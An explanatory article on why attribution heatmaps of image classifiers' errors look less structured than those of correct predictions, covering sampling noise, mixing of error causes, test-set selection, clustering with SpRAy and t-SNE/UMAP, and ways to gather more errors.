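# Why explanations of misclassified images look unstructured: small samples, test-set errors and real differences in model reasoning

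## What does it mean for explanations of errors to look unstructured?

An image classifier is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as cat, dog or truck. Attribution methods work out which parts of the picture contributed to the classifier's answer and show them as a heatmap over the image. Researchers use these heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that often appears with it, and they are particularly interested in the pictures it gets wrong. Heatmaps of wrong predictions often look less structured than those of correct ones, in that each is more scattered and the group shares less of a common pattern. There are several possible reasons for this, some of them unrelated to how the classifier works. For example, a good classifier makes few errors, so researchers have few heatmaps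 of errors to examine.

### What a classifier outputs

The network computes a score, called a logit, for every class on its list and predicts the class with the highest logit. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret such a score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

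Suppose a ten-class network gives a picture a logit of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax values are then about 0.70 for cat, 0.26 for dog and 0.005 for each of the rest, so the network predicts cat with a softmax confidence of 70%. This figure resembles a probability, but it need not match how often the network is right. If the recorded label is dog, the picture counts as an error even if it shows a cat and was mislabelled, because accuracy figures compare predictions only with recorded labels.

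### How attribution methods produce a heatmap

An attribution heatmap scores each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to one output of the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit of one chosen class, the explained class. The choice of class matters when the prediction is wrong, because the predicted class and the labelled class differ, and a heatmap for "cat" may not resemble a heatmap for "dog" on the same image.

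The common methods compute their scores differently. A plain gradient heatmap scores each pixel by how fast the logit changes as that pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often plain black, to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The pixel scores therefore add up to the difference between the two images' logits. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each mark where some visual feature occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids together, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image (Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues, 2026, *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN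 Model PD36-C*). Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score backwards from the output to the pixels, layer by layer, keeping the total roughly constant. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the logit falls.

The choice of method strongly affects how orderly a heatmap looks. Samek and colleagues saved heatmaps for one network, VGG-16, as compressed image files, since a simpler picture takes up less space. Occlusion heatmaps averaged about 700 bytes, those of layer-wise relevance propagation about 1,800 and those of Integrated Gradients about 5,800. These sizes differ partly because gradients in deep networks are noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient for "barbell" changed far more quickly than the prediction did.

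Explanation methods also disagree about which features matter most. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the features. There is generally no reference heatmap to settle such disagreements, because an expert would already need to know how the network decides in order to build one. A finding that errors look unstructured is therefore always specific to the explanation method and the class being explained.

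### Structure in one heatmap and structure across many

Explanations of errors can lack two kinds of structure. Single-map structure is how compact and coherent one heatmap is. Set-level structure is how much the heatmaps in a collection share patterns, which researchers look for by averaging the heatmaps, plotting them in two dimensions and clustering them.

A common measure for a single map is entropy. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates heatmaps of model uncertainty, uses a version by Bhatt and colleagues. Divide each pixel's absolute score by the total, so that the shares pᵢ sum to 1, and compute

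H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if a single pixel has the whole score, and ln n if all n pixels have equal shares. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the maximum is about 10.8. A heatmap that spreads its score evenly over a tenth of such an image has an entropy of 8.5, and one that spreads it over a hundredth has an entropy of 6.2. A cruder alternative is to measure area, as the smallest share of the image that holds, say, 80% of the total score.

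Neither measure depends on where in the image the score lies. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a compact heatmap across the frame leaves its entropy unchanged. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a map concentrated on the object and a map concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar concentration statistics. A wide heatmap can also be good. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), the occlusion map for a remote-sensing image with a large area of forest marks most of the pixels as relevant and is easy to read, but its sparseness score is only 0.08, compared with 0.47 for a map from layer-wise relevance propagation. If a classifier makes most of its errors on classes that fill the frame, the heatmaps of its errors will be wider than average for reasons unrelated to the predictions being wrong.

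The simplest way to summarise a collection of heatmaps is to average them pixel by pixel and measure the contrast between the brightest region and the rest. Another way is to group similar heatmaps into clusters and compute their separability, meaning how far apart the cluster centres lie compared with the spread inside each cluster. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced such clustering as a way to find a model's prediction strategies, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added separability scores. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people around it, and the name now stands for models that reach the right answer using the wrong cue. Examining the whole collection matters because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026)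 notes, individual heatmaps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids such behaviour.

Individual heatmaps can have clear structure even when their average does not, and vice versa. If every heatmap of a cat highlights a small spot on the ear, but the ear is in a different place in each photograph, the average is a grey blur. When noisy heatmaps all share a faint spot in one corner, that spot shows clearly in their average.

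Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared average saliency maps for correct and wrong predictions in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their synthetic images contained one or two crosses, in any position, and a small box in one of the two bottom corners. In the training images, the box's corner indicated the number of crosses. They reversed this rule in the test images, so a model that relied on the box gave wrong answers. The average Integrated Gradients maps for correct and wrong predictions clearly differed, as one would expect with a cue in a fixed position. On chest X-rays they saw no such obvious difference, which shows that averages for errors do not always look different from averages for correct predictions. However, they compared the averages by eye, and the models may still have relied on different features in the X-rays they got wrong,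 at places that vary from patient to patient.

### What a shortage of errors can and cannot do

An attribution method computes a heatmap from one image, one trained model and one explained class, together with fixed settings such as the reference image. The other images in the test set do not affect the result. If we randomly delete 9,000 of the heatmaps for 9,500 correct predictions, the remaining 500 do not change. Their mean entropy may differ slightly from that of the full set by chance, but it will not be higher on average. Having few errors can hide structure across the set of heatmaps, but it cannot make individual heatmaps more scattered on average.

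Averages and clusters are more sensitive to small samples because they combine many heatmaps. With only a few heatmaps, details specific to each photograph, such as the cat's position or the background, show up as blotches in the average and hide a weak common pattern. Three heatmaps that belong to the same cluster are also hard to distinguish from three unrelated ones.

This argument applies to a fixed, trained model. A shortage of training images for some class may well produce a worse model, which may produce different heatmaps. That difference would come from the model itself, so collecting more of its errors would not remove it.

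Published descriptions of scattered errors mostly concern the map for a single image, so a small number of errors cannot fully explain the scatter. In a plant disease study, Sherifi and colleagues describe some Grad-CAM maps of errors as diffuse and low in contrast, spread over the entire leaf. Maps of other errors in the same study were compact and concentrated on a region where the symptoms of two diseases look alike.

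*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026) reports a similar observation for a network trained to sort retinal scans into three disease classes and a normal class. The Grad-CAM maps of the network's errors appeared less focal than those of its correct predictions, with elongated, multi-lobed or separate patches. The comparison covers only four wrong and four correct predictions, all for scans of the same disease, and with eight images chance can easily produce a difference in either direction. The paper describes the difference only qualitatively and does not measure it.

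### Counting the errors in a typical test set

A classifier that is 95% accurate on a test set of 10,000 images, with 1,000 from each of ten classes, gets 9,500 images right and 500 wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across the predicted classes, each class has about 50 wrong predictions and 950 correct ones.

The 50 images wrongly predicted as dog are still a mixture. They may include cats, horses and trucks, and a cat and a truck were probably misclassified for different reasons. Pooling them blurs whatever pattern each kind has. This effect, mixing, is separate from sampling noise, the chance variation that comes from having only some of the possible images. Collecting more images of the same kinds reduces sampling noise but not mixing. Mixing can be reduced by dividing the errors into confusion pairs, each a combination of labelled class and wrongly predicted class, such as cat predicted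 as dog. But ten classes make 10 × 9 = 90 confusion pairs, so 500 errors leave an average of about 5.6 images per pair.

Real errors are not spread evenly. The retinal classifier is close to this example in size and accuracy (95.03%), and its confusion matrix gives an idea of how its errors are distributed.

| | Ten-class example | Retinal classifier of Sherifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,933 |
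| Correct predictions | 9,500 | 10,390 |
| Errors | 500 | 543 |
| Correct predictions per predicted class | about 950 | 852 to 4,959 |
| Errors per predicted class | about 50 | 37 to 285 |
| Confusion pairs | 90 | 12 |
| Errors per confusion pair | about 5.6 | 3 to 176 |

Half of the 543 errors fall into two confusion pairs, in which the network misclassified either abnormal blood-vessel growth or a normal retina as drusen (small deposits in the retina). An analyst could make a reasonable average heatmap from the 176 errors in the larger pair, but the smallest of all the pairs has only three images.

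### Four candidate explanations

When the heatmaps of errors look less structured than those of correct predictions, there are four candidate explanations:

- Sampling noise: there are so few errors that chance differences between images hide the patterns their heatmaps share.
- Selection of the errors: the images that a test set turns up as errors are an unusual collection, with more than their share of ambiguous pictures and wrong labels.
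- Effects of the attribution method: the method gives more diffuse or noisier heatmaps under conditions that are common among errors, such as low confidence, even where the model relied on the same kind of evidence.
- Real error mechanisms: the model went wrong in repeatable ways by relying on different parts of the image, for instance on a background that usually accompanies another class.

Sampling noise affects only averages, plots and clusters. Selection, method effects and real mechanisms can also change individual heatmaps, and there is at least anecdotal evidence for each. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) reproduces supposed errors with doubtful labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One image is wrongly labelled "missile", and another is labelled "spider web" but shows a prominent spider.

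On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found lower average confidence for misclassified images at every confidence threshold it examined. Low confidence may in turn go with untidy heatmaps. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) links less confident predictions with Grad-CAM maps that are diffuse or off target, but shows only four scans as examples.

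*Cluster Paths* (2025), which applied four attribution methods to portraits of celebrities, may show a real difference in how a model reasons when it misclassifies an image. The scores generally fell on the hair in two correctly classified portraits, but on the eyes, noses and mouths in two misclassified ones. Four portraits are too few to settle much, but the heatmaps of these errors still had structure, with the scores on a different part of the picture.

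Several of these explanations can hold at once, even within one confusion pair. Of six cats predicted as dogs, two might carry the wrong label. Three might be blurred photographs that the model classified with low confidence, resulting in diffuse heatmaps. The sixth might show a cat on a lead, with the heatmap concentrated on the lead because leads usually accompany dogs in the training images. This error would have a real mechanism behind it, but with no similar images in the test set, its heatmap would look unrelated to the others.

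## How much structure is lost when there are only a few errors?

The loss depends on how the analyst summarises the heatmaps. In the ten-class example, the average heatmap of the 500 errors is about 4.4 times as noisy as that of the 9,500 correct predictions, but it can still show a strong pattern. Clusters and two-dimensional plots lose more structure, because a pattern that occurs in one image out of twenty may appear only two or three times among the errors of a class.

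### Noise in an average heatmap

A single pixel's score varies from one heatmap to the next, with some standard deviation σ. If the images are independent, the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the average score, known as its standard error, is therefore σ/√n.

The standard error of the average is 0.010σ for the 9,500 correct predictions and 0.045σ for the 500 errors, a ratio of √19, or about 4.4. Within one predicted class, with 950 correct predictions and 50 errors, the ratio is the same but the standard errors rise to 0.032σ and 0.141σ.

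Suppose the heatmaps share a weak pattern that raises certain pixels by 0.1 standard deviations. In an average of 9,500 heatmaps, these pixels are 9.7 standard errors above the rest and easy to see. In an average of 500, they are only 2.2 standard errors above the rest. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 640 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would rise that far by chance. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores, so these chance peaks merge into blotches that are easy to mistake for features. With 50 heatmaps, the pattern is only 0.7 standard errors above the rest and is lost in the noise. A pattern ten times as strong would be 7 standard errors above the rest even with 50 heatmaps.

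Noise also adds contrast. If there is no pattern and the pixels vary independently, the brightest of 50,176 pixels lies about 4.2 standard errors above the mean, which is 0.19σ for the 500 errors and 0.04σ for the 9,500 correct predictions. Contrast, measured as the brightest pixel minus the mean, would then be higher for the errors. Small samples tend to make averages speckled, so a small sample is not a good explanation if the average heatmap of the errors is flatter than that of the correct predictions.

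The factor of 4.4 depends on two assumptions. One is that the images are independent, which is often false in medical data because several scans may come from one patient. If each patient contributes m scans whose scores have a correlation of ρ, then n scans are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 500 misclassified scans are equivalent to about 167 independent ones.

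The other assumption is that σ is the same for errors and correct predictions. If the heatmaps of errors vary more, with a σ 50% larger, the ratio rises from 4.4 to 6.5. Sample size accounts for only the factor of 4.4, which an analyst can remove by averaging the heatmaps of a matched subsample of 500 correct predictions instead of all 9,500.

### Distances between two averages

One way to compare errors with correct predictions is to compute the distance between their average heatmaps. This distance is biased when either sample is small.

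Let m₁ be the average heatmap of n₁ errors and m₂ that of n₂ correct predictions, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages that an unlimited supply of images would give. At any one pixel, the expected squared difference between m₁ and m₂ is the squared true difference plus the variances of the two averages. Adding up all the pixels gives

E‖m₁ − m₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₂)/n₂

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the individual heatmaps, and the trace, tr, sums the variances of all the pixels. The last two terms are positive even when μ₁ and μ₂ are identical, so the average heatmaps of two groups that do not differ will still be some distance apart.

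If errors and correct predictions have identical distributions of heatmaps, with total variance T, the expected squared distance between the average of 500 errors and the average of 9,500 correct predictions is T/500 + T/9,500, or 20T/9,500. If an analyst splits the correct predictions into two random halves of 4,750 as a baseline, the expected squared distance between their averages is only 4T/9,500. The errors then appear five times as far from the correct predictions, in squared distance, as the correct predictions are from each other, entirely because of the group sizes. Within one class, with a tenth as many images, the expected squared distance between errors and correct predictions is ten times larger, at 20T/950.

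An analyst can correct for this bias by estimating the two trace terms from the data and subtracting them, although the result may be slightly negative when the true distance is near zero. Correlations between pixels make the distance vary more from one sample to another, but they do not change the bias, because the trace contains only variances.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes a similar difficulty in testing whether a model responds to an artefact such as a watermark. The paper calls it naive to compare the mean and covariance of the model's outputs for images with and without the artefact, partly because the comparison may not be decisive when samples are limited. Covariances need even more data than means. Fifty heatmaps can vary around their mean in at most 49 independent directions, so even if the analyst shrinks them to 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 dimensions, the sample contains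 no information about variation in the other 351.

### Averaging errors that have different causes

Suppose a group of heatmaps contains K patterns, each in a different part of the image and each present in 1/K of the heatmaps. A pattern raises the score of its pixels by h in the heatmaps where it is present, but by only h/K in the group average, because the other heatmaps add nothing there. If the patterns are not equally common, each raises the average by h times its share of the heatmaps. This increase does not depend on the number of images, so a larger sample does not reduce mixing.

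*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* illustrates this with pictures of ships. The network relied on the wheelhouse for some ships and on the sails or the bow for others, and the individual heatmaps looked very different. The average of these heatmaps marked only the centre of the image, where ships usually are.

The ships also show that correct predictions can be mixed too, since a network can have several ways of getting a class right. Mixing can therefore explain why errors look less structured than correct predictions only if a group of errors contains more patterns than a comparable group of correct predictions, or patterns that overlap less. This is plausible for the 50 images wrongly predicted as dog, which may come from nine different classes, but the analyst needs to check it.

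Sampling noise and the mixing of different patterns make each other worse. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which the heatmaps for "dog" contain nine equally common patterns that do not overlap, each with a contrast of 0.5σ. It compares 50 errors with 950 correct predictions, first pooled and then divided perfectly by pattern.

| | 50 errors | 950 correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of each pattern, pooled | 0.056σ | 0.056σ |
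| Standard error, pooled | 0.141σ | 0.032σ |
| Contrast in standard errors, pooled | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Images per pattern, divided | 5.6 | 106 |
| Contrast of each pattern, divided | 0.5σ | 0.5σ |
| Standard error, divided | 0.424σ | 0.097σ |
| Contrast in standard errors, divided | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Sorting the images makes each pattern more visible by a factor of √9, or 3, for both correct predictions and errors. This is enough to show the patterns clearly in the correct predictions but not in the errors, so an analyst who sees no pattern in the sorted errors cannot conclude that there is none.

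The errors also have to be divided into the right groups. Sorting them by confusion pair is easy because the labels are known, but the errors within one pair, such as cats predicted as dogs, may have several causes. Clustering is used to find groups that cannot be identified from the labels.

### How Spectral Relevance Analysis finds groups

The clustering method in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* is called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It groups images by what the model relied on, so its input is the heatmaps and not the pictures themselves. It works as follows:

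1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, typically all the images of one class. The original method uses layer-wise relevance propagation, but other attribution methods would also work.
2. Normalise the heatmaps, for instance by blurring and rescaling them, so that a shift of a pixel or two makes little difference. Then shrink them all to the same small size. This speeds up the later steps and reduces the number of noisy dimensions.
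3. Build a graph with one node per heatmap and link each heatmap to the k others most similar to it. A common choice for the weight of a link is exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the two heatmaps and w is a width that the analyst sets. Heatmaps that are not neighbours have a weight of zero.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹S. S is the table of link weights, D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each heatmap's links, and I is the identity matrix. Then list the eigenvalues of L from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. If four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, there are probably four well-separated clusters.
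5. Take the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues. They supply a few coordinates for each heatmap, known as its spectral embedding, and a standard algorithm such as k-means can sort the heatmaps into clusters on that basis.
6. If desired, plot the heatmaps in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which place similar items close together.

The eigenvalues can be used to count clusters because each separate group in the graph contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero, and groups with a few links between them contribute values slightly above zero. For two groups, let a be the share of the first group's link weight that leads to the second, and b the share of the second group's that leads to the first. If these shares are the same for every member and each group is well connected internally, the second eigenvalue is a + b. For example, if 5% of each group's link weight leads to the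 other, the second eigenvalue is 0.1.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* applied the method to photographs of horses and an older type of classifier than neural networks, and found four strategies. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag was a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures, and it had gone unnoticed in this widely used dataset. Pasting such a tag onto a picture of a car changed the prediction from car to horse.

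SpRAy also revealed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, usually plain sky blue, added at the edges of the picture to make it square. People who looked through the heatmaps by hand had missed this.

The source tag produced two clusters, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. This is probably because SpRAy, when applied to pixel heatmaps, compares them position by position, and the tag lands in different places in the two formats. This is a serious limitation for a small set of errors, since a single error mechanism may split into groups too small to detect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a possible remedy: clustering attribution scores from a deeper layer of the network. Single channels there often respond to a whole concept, such as a watermark, and the concept's position can matter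 less.

### Rare patterns in a small sample

A pattern that occurs in 5% of cases appears, on average, 47 or 48 times among the 950 correct predictions for dog but only two or three times among the 50 errors. If each error has an independent 5% chance of showing the pattern, there is an 8% chance that none of the 50 does, and only a 10% chance that five or more do. Collecting 950 wrong predictions for dog at the same accuracy would require a test set of about 190,000 images.

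SpRAy can easily miss a group of three. Suppose k is 10 and all links have equal weight. In the large sample, each of the 48 members can have all ten of its nearest neighbours within the group. If 5% of their links still lead outside, the second eigenvalue is about 0.05, and the group shows up as a separate cluster. In the small sample, a member of a group of three has only two possible neighbours inside the group, so at least eight of its ten links lead outside. The corresponding value of a + b is about 0.85, far from zero.

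A very distinctive group may still be visible, because the weight of a link falls with distance and the eight outside links may then have little effect. The analyst could also lower k to 2 or 3, but then heatmaps that resemble each other by coincidence also form small, separate clusters, and there is no good way to tell these from a real group of three by looking at the clusters alone.

More common patterns are easier to detect. A cue as frequent as the source tag, which is present in a fifth of the images, would appear in about ten of the 50 errors, enough to form a loose cluster. The method does not need enormous samples. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* notes that early applications mostly used datasets of hundreds of images.

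The separability scores in that paper are also unreliable when there are few heatmaps. They come from Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the clusters. The paper averages the scores over several clusterings of each class and uses the average to rank classes by how likely they are to hide an artefact. But when there are about as many coordinates as heatmaps, some direction can nearly always separate any grouping perfectly, even a random one. Six cats predicted as dogs, described by five coordinates each, could receive a perfect score even if they had nothing in common.

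In its main experiments, the *Reproducibility study* used SpRAy to label groups in datasets where some groups were extremely small, and reports that the method struggled with severe imbalance and with complex features. This result is relevant to errors because the small groups consisted of images in which a misleading cue pointed to the wrong class, and a model that relies on the cue tends to misclassify such images. In an easier case, half of the images of the digit 0 were red and the rest white, and the plot showed two distinct clusters, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

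### What t-SNE and UMAP do with few points

t-SNE and UMAP first find each point's close neighbours in the original data, then arrange the points on a plane by pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. The analyst chooses roughly how many neighbours each point has. UMAP's default is 15, while t-SNE's setting, called perplexity, is usually between 5 and 50.

The same number of neighbours is a larger share of a smaller sample. For 950 correct predictions, 15 neighbours are 1.6% of the sample, so UMAP can preserve fairly fine groupings. For 50 errors, they are 30% of the sample, so a member of a group of three has at most two neighbours from its own group and is pulled towards at least 13 from outside it. In a confusion pair with six images, every heatmap is a neighbour of every other, and the plot can hardly show any grouping. Lowering the number of neighbours can make UMAP,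 like SpRAy, break pure noise into convincing clumps. If a plot of 50 errors shows a shapeless cloud and a plot of 950 correct predictions shows clear islands, this is therefore weak evidence of a difference, because 50 correct predictions might look just as shapeless.

These plots are hard to interpret even with plenty of points. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, gave UMAP a set of points on a rolled-up sheet, then added 10 and later 20 more points on the same sheet. The shape of the data stayed the same, but the plots differed considerably. Two older methods, principal component analysis and Isomap, produced the same picture each time.

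The opposite experiment added a line of points perpendicular to a flat sheet, or heavy noise in the third dimension. UMAP's plots stayed much the same, while the older methods' plots showed the change. An analyst who adds a few newly collected errors to a plot may therefore see the islands rearrange without a meaningful change in the data, or may miss a new kind of error.

Draganov and Dohn also ran an informal test of how much people can learn from such plots. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using a low learning rate so that it improved slowly, and used t-SNE and UMAP to plot the output of its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network was about 70% accurate at one stage and more than 90% accurate at the other three. They showed the plots to colleagues and asked them to pick out the badly trained network. The colleagues succeeded about half the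 time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

So the plots contained some information about the network's quality, but not enough to rely on, even though one network made at least roughly three times as many errors as the others. Draganov and Dohn do not give the number of colleagues. Their plots showed the network's internal features, not attribution heatmaps. Their test is a reason to be careful with such plots in general, but it does not measure the effect of having few errors, because they did not vary the number of points. The practice is common, and they list 45 papers that use t-SNE or UMAP plots to examine what a network has learned.

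### A case study that blames scarce errors

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) attributes a poor result to a shortage of errors. The study used a ResNet18 network on RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as truck, cat and frog. The network was 96.73% accurate on 5,000 test images and made 163 errors, so the case resembles the ten-class example at half the size.

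Hu and colleagues' heatmaps are grids that compare 18 concepts, such as wheels, ears and metallic, with one another, rather than attribution heatmaps over pixels. To fill in a grid, they translate the network's internal description of an image into that of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and check which concept in each pair the description matches better. The cell for "metallic > ears" contains a 1 if metallic matches better and a 0 otherwise. A summary heatmap for a group of images records the share of images with a 1 in each cell. Because a summary heatmap is an average over images, the arithmetic of small samples still applies to it.

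Hu and colleagues attributed eight of the 28 truck misclassifications to the encoder, the part of the network that describes the image, and 14 to the head, the final layer that turns the description into class scores. They left out the other six because CLIP misclassified those trucks as well. They then compared each group's summary heatmap with that of the 474 correctly classified trucks. The average difference per cell was 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. They say the difference is larger for the encoder errors because the grids describe the encoder's output.

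Chance could produce figures of this size. If a typical comparison came out the same way for 80% of trucks, the share among eight randomly chosen trucks would differ from the share in the large group by about 0.11 per cell on average, and the share among 14 by about 0.08. This check is rough because the real shares vary from cell to cell, but it suggests that much of the contrast between the two kinds of error may come from the group sizes. The larger differences that Hu and colleagues report for individual comparisons, such as "wheels > tail", range from 0.25 (two trucks in a group of eight) to 0.45.

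They also used the grids to detect errors without knowing the correct label. For each predicted class, they built one summary heatmap from correct predictions and one from errors, using 75% of the images of each kind, then set every cell to 0 or 1 using a threshold. They flagged a new image as a probable error if its grid overlapped more with the error heatmap than with the correct one. The ten error heatmaps were built from only about 122 errors, or 12 per class, compared with about 360 correct predictions per class. The remaining 25% of the images, used for testing, included only about 41 errors.

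Overall, the method detected 16.3% of the errors and left 95.1% of the correct predictions unflagged. Detection rates for individual classes are much higher, from 50% to 100%. The overall and class rates cannot both be right if they describe the same test, because an overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest class rates. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and its introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%. The class rates are also very uncertain, because each is based on about four errors. If the 75% for dogs means three out of four images, a 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

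Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute the low overall rate to the small number of errors, which made the error heatmaps imprecise. They used a threshold of 0.6 in their tests on deliberately manipulated images. If they used the same threshold here, a cell whose true share is 0.7 should become a 1, but with 12 images it would become a 0 about 28% of the time. With 360 images, this would almost never happen.

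However, they did not test their small-sample explanation. They could have rebuilt the heatmaps of correct predictions from 12 images per class to see whether detection became similarly poor, or varied the number of errors. Another possible explanation is that each error heatmap mixes images of different classes. The one for "truck", for example, pools cars, ships and anything else that the network mistook for a truck.

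The paper comes closest to testing this in its work on manipulated images. One type of manipulation fooled the network on all 5,000 test images, so about 3,750 errors were available for building the heatmaps instead of 122. The method then detected 67.8% of the manipulated images and left 79.2% of the normal ones unflagged. Detection was much better with more errors, but there were also more false alarms. However, about 93% of these errors arose in the encoder, compared with roughly 40% of the ordinary errors that Hu and colleagues could classify, so the improvement may have little to do with the number of images.

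## What changes when errors come only from the test set?

Researchers usually take errors from the test set because a network makes so few on its training images. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network with 99.9% accuracy on the 50,000 training images and 95% on the 10,000 test images makes 50 training errors and 500 test errors. Even 500 errors is not many, and some of them are wrong labels rather than mistakes by the network.

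### Why training errors are few and odd

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise the score of the recorded label on each training image. A large network can fit even images that no general rule covers, by memorising their details. The training images it still gets wrong after many passes are often odd, such as a photograph taken from a strange angle or a picture whose label contradicts the labels of many similar pictures.

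Memorisation also hides wrong labels in the training set. Suppose the training set and the test set each contain a picture of a cat that someone labelled "dog". If the network has memorised the training picture, it predicts dog, which counts as correct. It will probably predict cat for the test picture, which counts as an error.

In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on image models, Fel (2024) explains only test images. He sees no objection in principle to using training images, but he considers the question open and leaves them out as a precaution.

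### Comparing training images with test images

Comparing the 500 test errors with the 49,950 correct training predictions mixes the effect of being wrong with the effect of whether the network saw the image during training. The second effect alone can change a heatmap.

One reason is that some features, by coincidence, distinguish the classes only in the training set. *Stolen Memories* (2019) gives the example of a network that recognises people. If one person happens to wear sunglasses in many training photographs, the network may learn to use sunglasses to identify that person. A heatmap for one of these photographs could then highlight the sunglasses, although they help little in recognising the person in new pictures.

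Privacy research provides evidence of such differences, because an attacker can use heatmaps to tell whether an image was in the training set. *SoK* (2026), a review of these attacks, describes work by Shokri and colleagues in which the variance of the scores in a gradient heatmap helped separate training images from unseen ones. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation generally revealed less. The strength of the effect depended on the number of classes, the input size and how much the network had overfitted, meaning how much better it had learned its training data than the general task.

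According to *SoK*, unusual and difficult images are often the easiest for such attacks to identify. Memorisation may therefore have the largest effect on the kinds of image that the network would misclassify without training on them.

Altering parts of an image can also affect a network's confidence differently for training images than for unseen ones. Liu and colleagues used heatmaps from seven explanation methods to find the most and least relevant pixels, altered those regions and recorded how the network's confidence fell. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an attack using these records ranked a random training image as more likely to be from the training set than a random unseen one about 92% of the time. Much of this success may have come from altering the images rather than from the heatmaps, since a version without heatmaps also beat older attacks by a wide margin.

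The simplest way to avoid the problem is to take both correct and wrong predictions from the test set. An analyst who also wants to use training images can first compare correct training predictions with correct test predictions for the same classes. Any difference beyond chance is probably due to memorisation.

### Ways to collect more errors

The table below applies several ways of collecting errors to the ten-class example. The overlap between the seeds and the accuracy on blurred images are illustrative assumptions.

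| Source of errors | Heatmaps of errors | Distinct images | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set, 95% accuracy | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Out-of-fold predictions for 50,000 training images, 94% accuracy | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Five training seeds, original test set | 2,500 | 1,300 | 5 |
| 50,000 further test images, 95% accuracy | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Blurred copies of the test images, 70% accuracy | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |

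An out-of-fold prediction is a prediction for a training image by a network that trained without that image. The analyst divides the 50,000 training images into five folds of 10,000 and trains five networks, each on four of the folds. Each network classifies the remaining fold. If training on a fifth less data makes these networks slightly less accurate than the original, at 94%, each makes 600 errors, for a total of 3,000.

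With about six times as many errors, the standard error of the average heatmap falls from 0.045σ to 0.018σ, and the average number of errors per confusion pair rises from 5.6 to about 33. A pattern that occurs in 5% of the errors would appear about 15 times among the 300 wrong predictions for dog, instead of two or three times among 50.

However, these errors come from five different networks, none of which is the one the analyst set out to explain. The original network would also avoid some of these errors on similar unseen images, since it misclassifies only 500 images per 10,000.

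Differences between the networks can cancel out much of the gain in precision. If 1% of the variance in a pixel's score comes from differences between networks that affect all the heatmaps of a network alike, averaging over five networks divides this part of the variance by five, however many images each network contributes. The average of the 3,000 heatmaps then has a standard error of 0.048σ as an estimate for networks of this kind in general. This is no better than the standard error of 0.045σ from averaging 500 errors to estimate the heatmap of a single network. Subtracting the average heatmap of the correct predictions from that of the errors within each fold, and then averaging the five differences, removes any effect that a network has on all its heatmaps equally.

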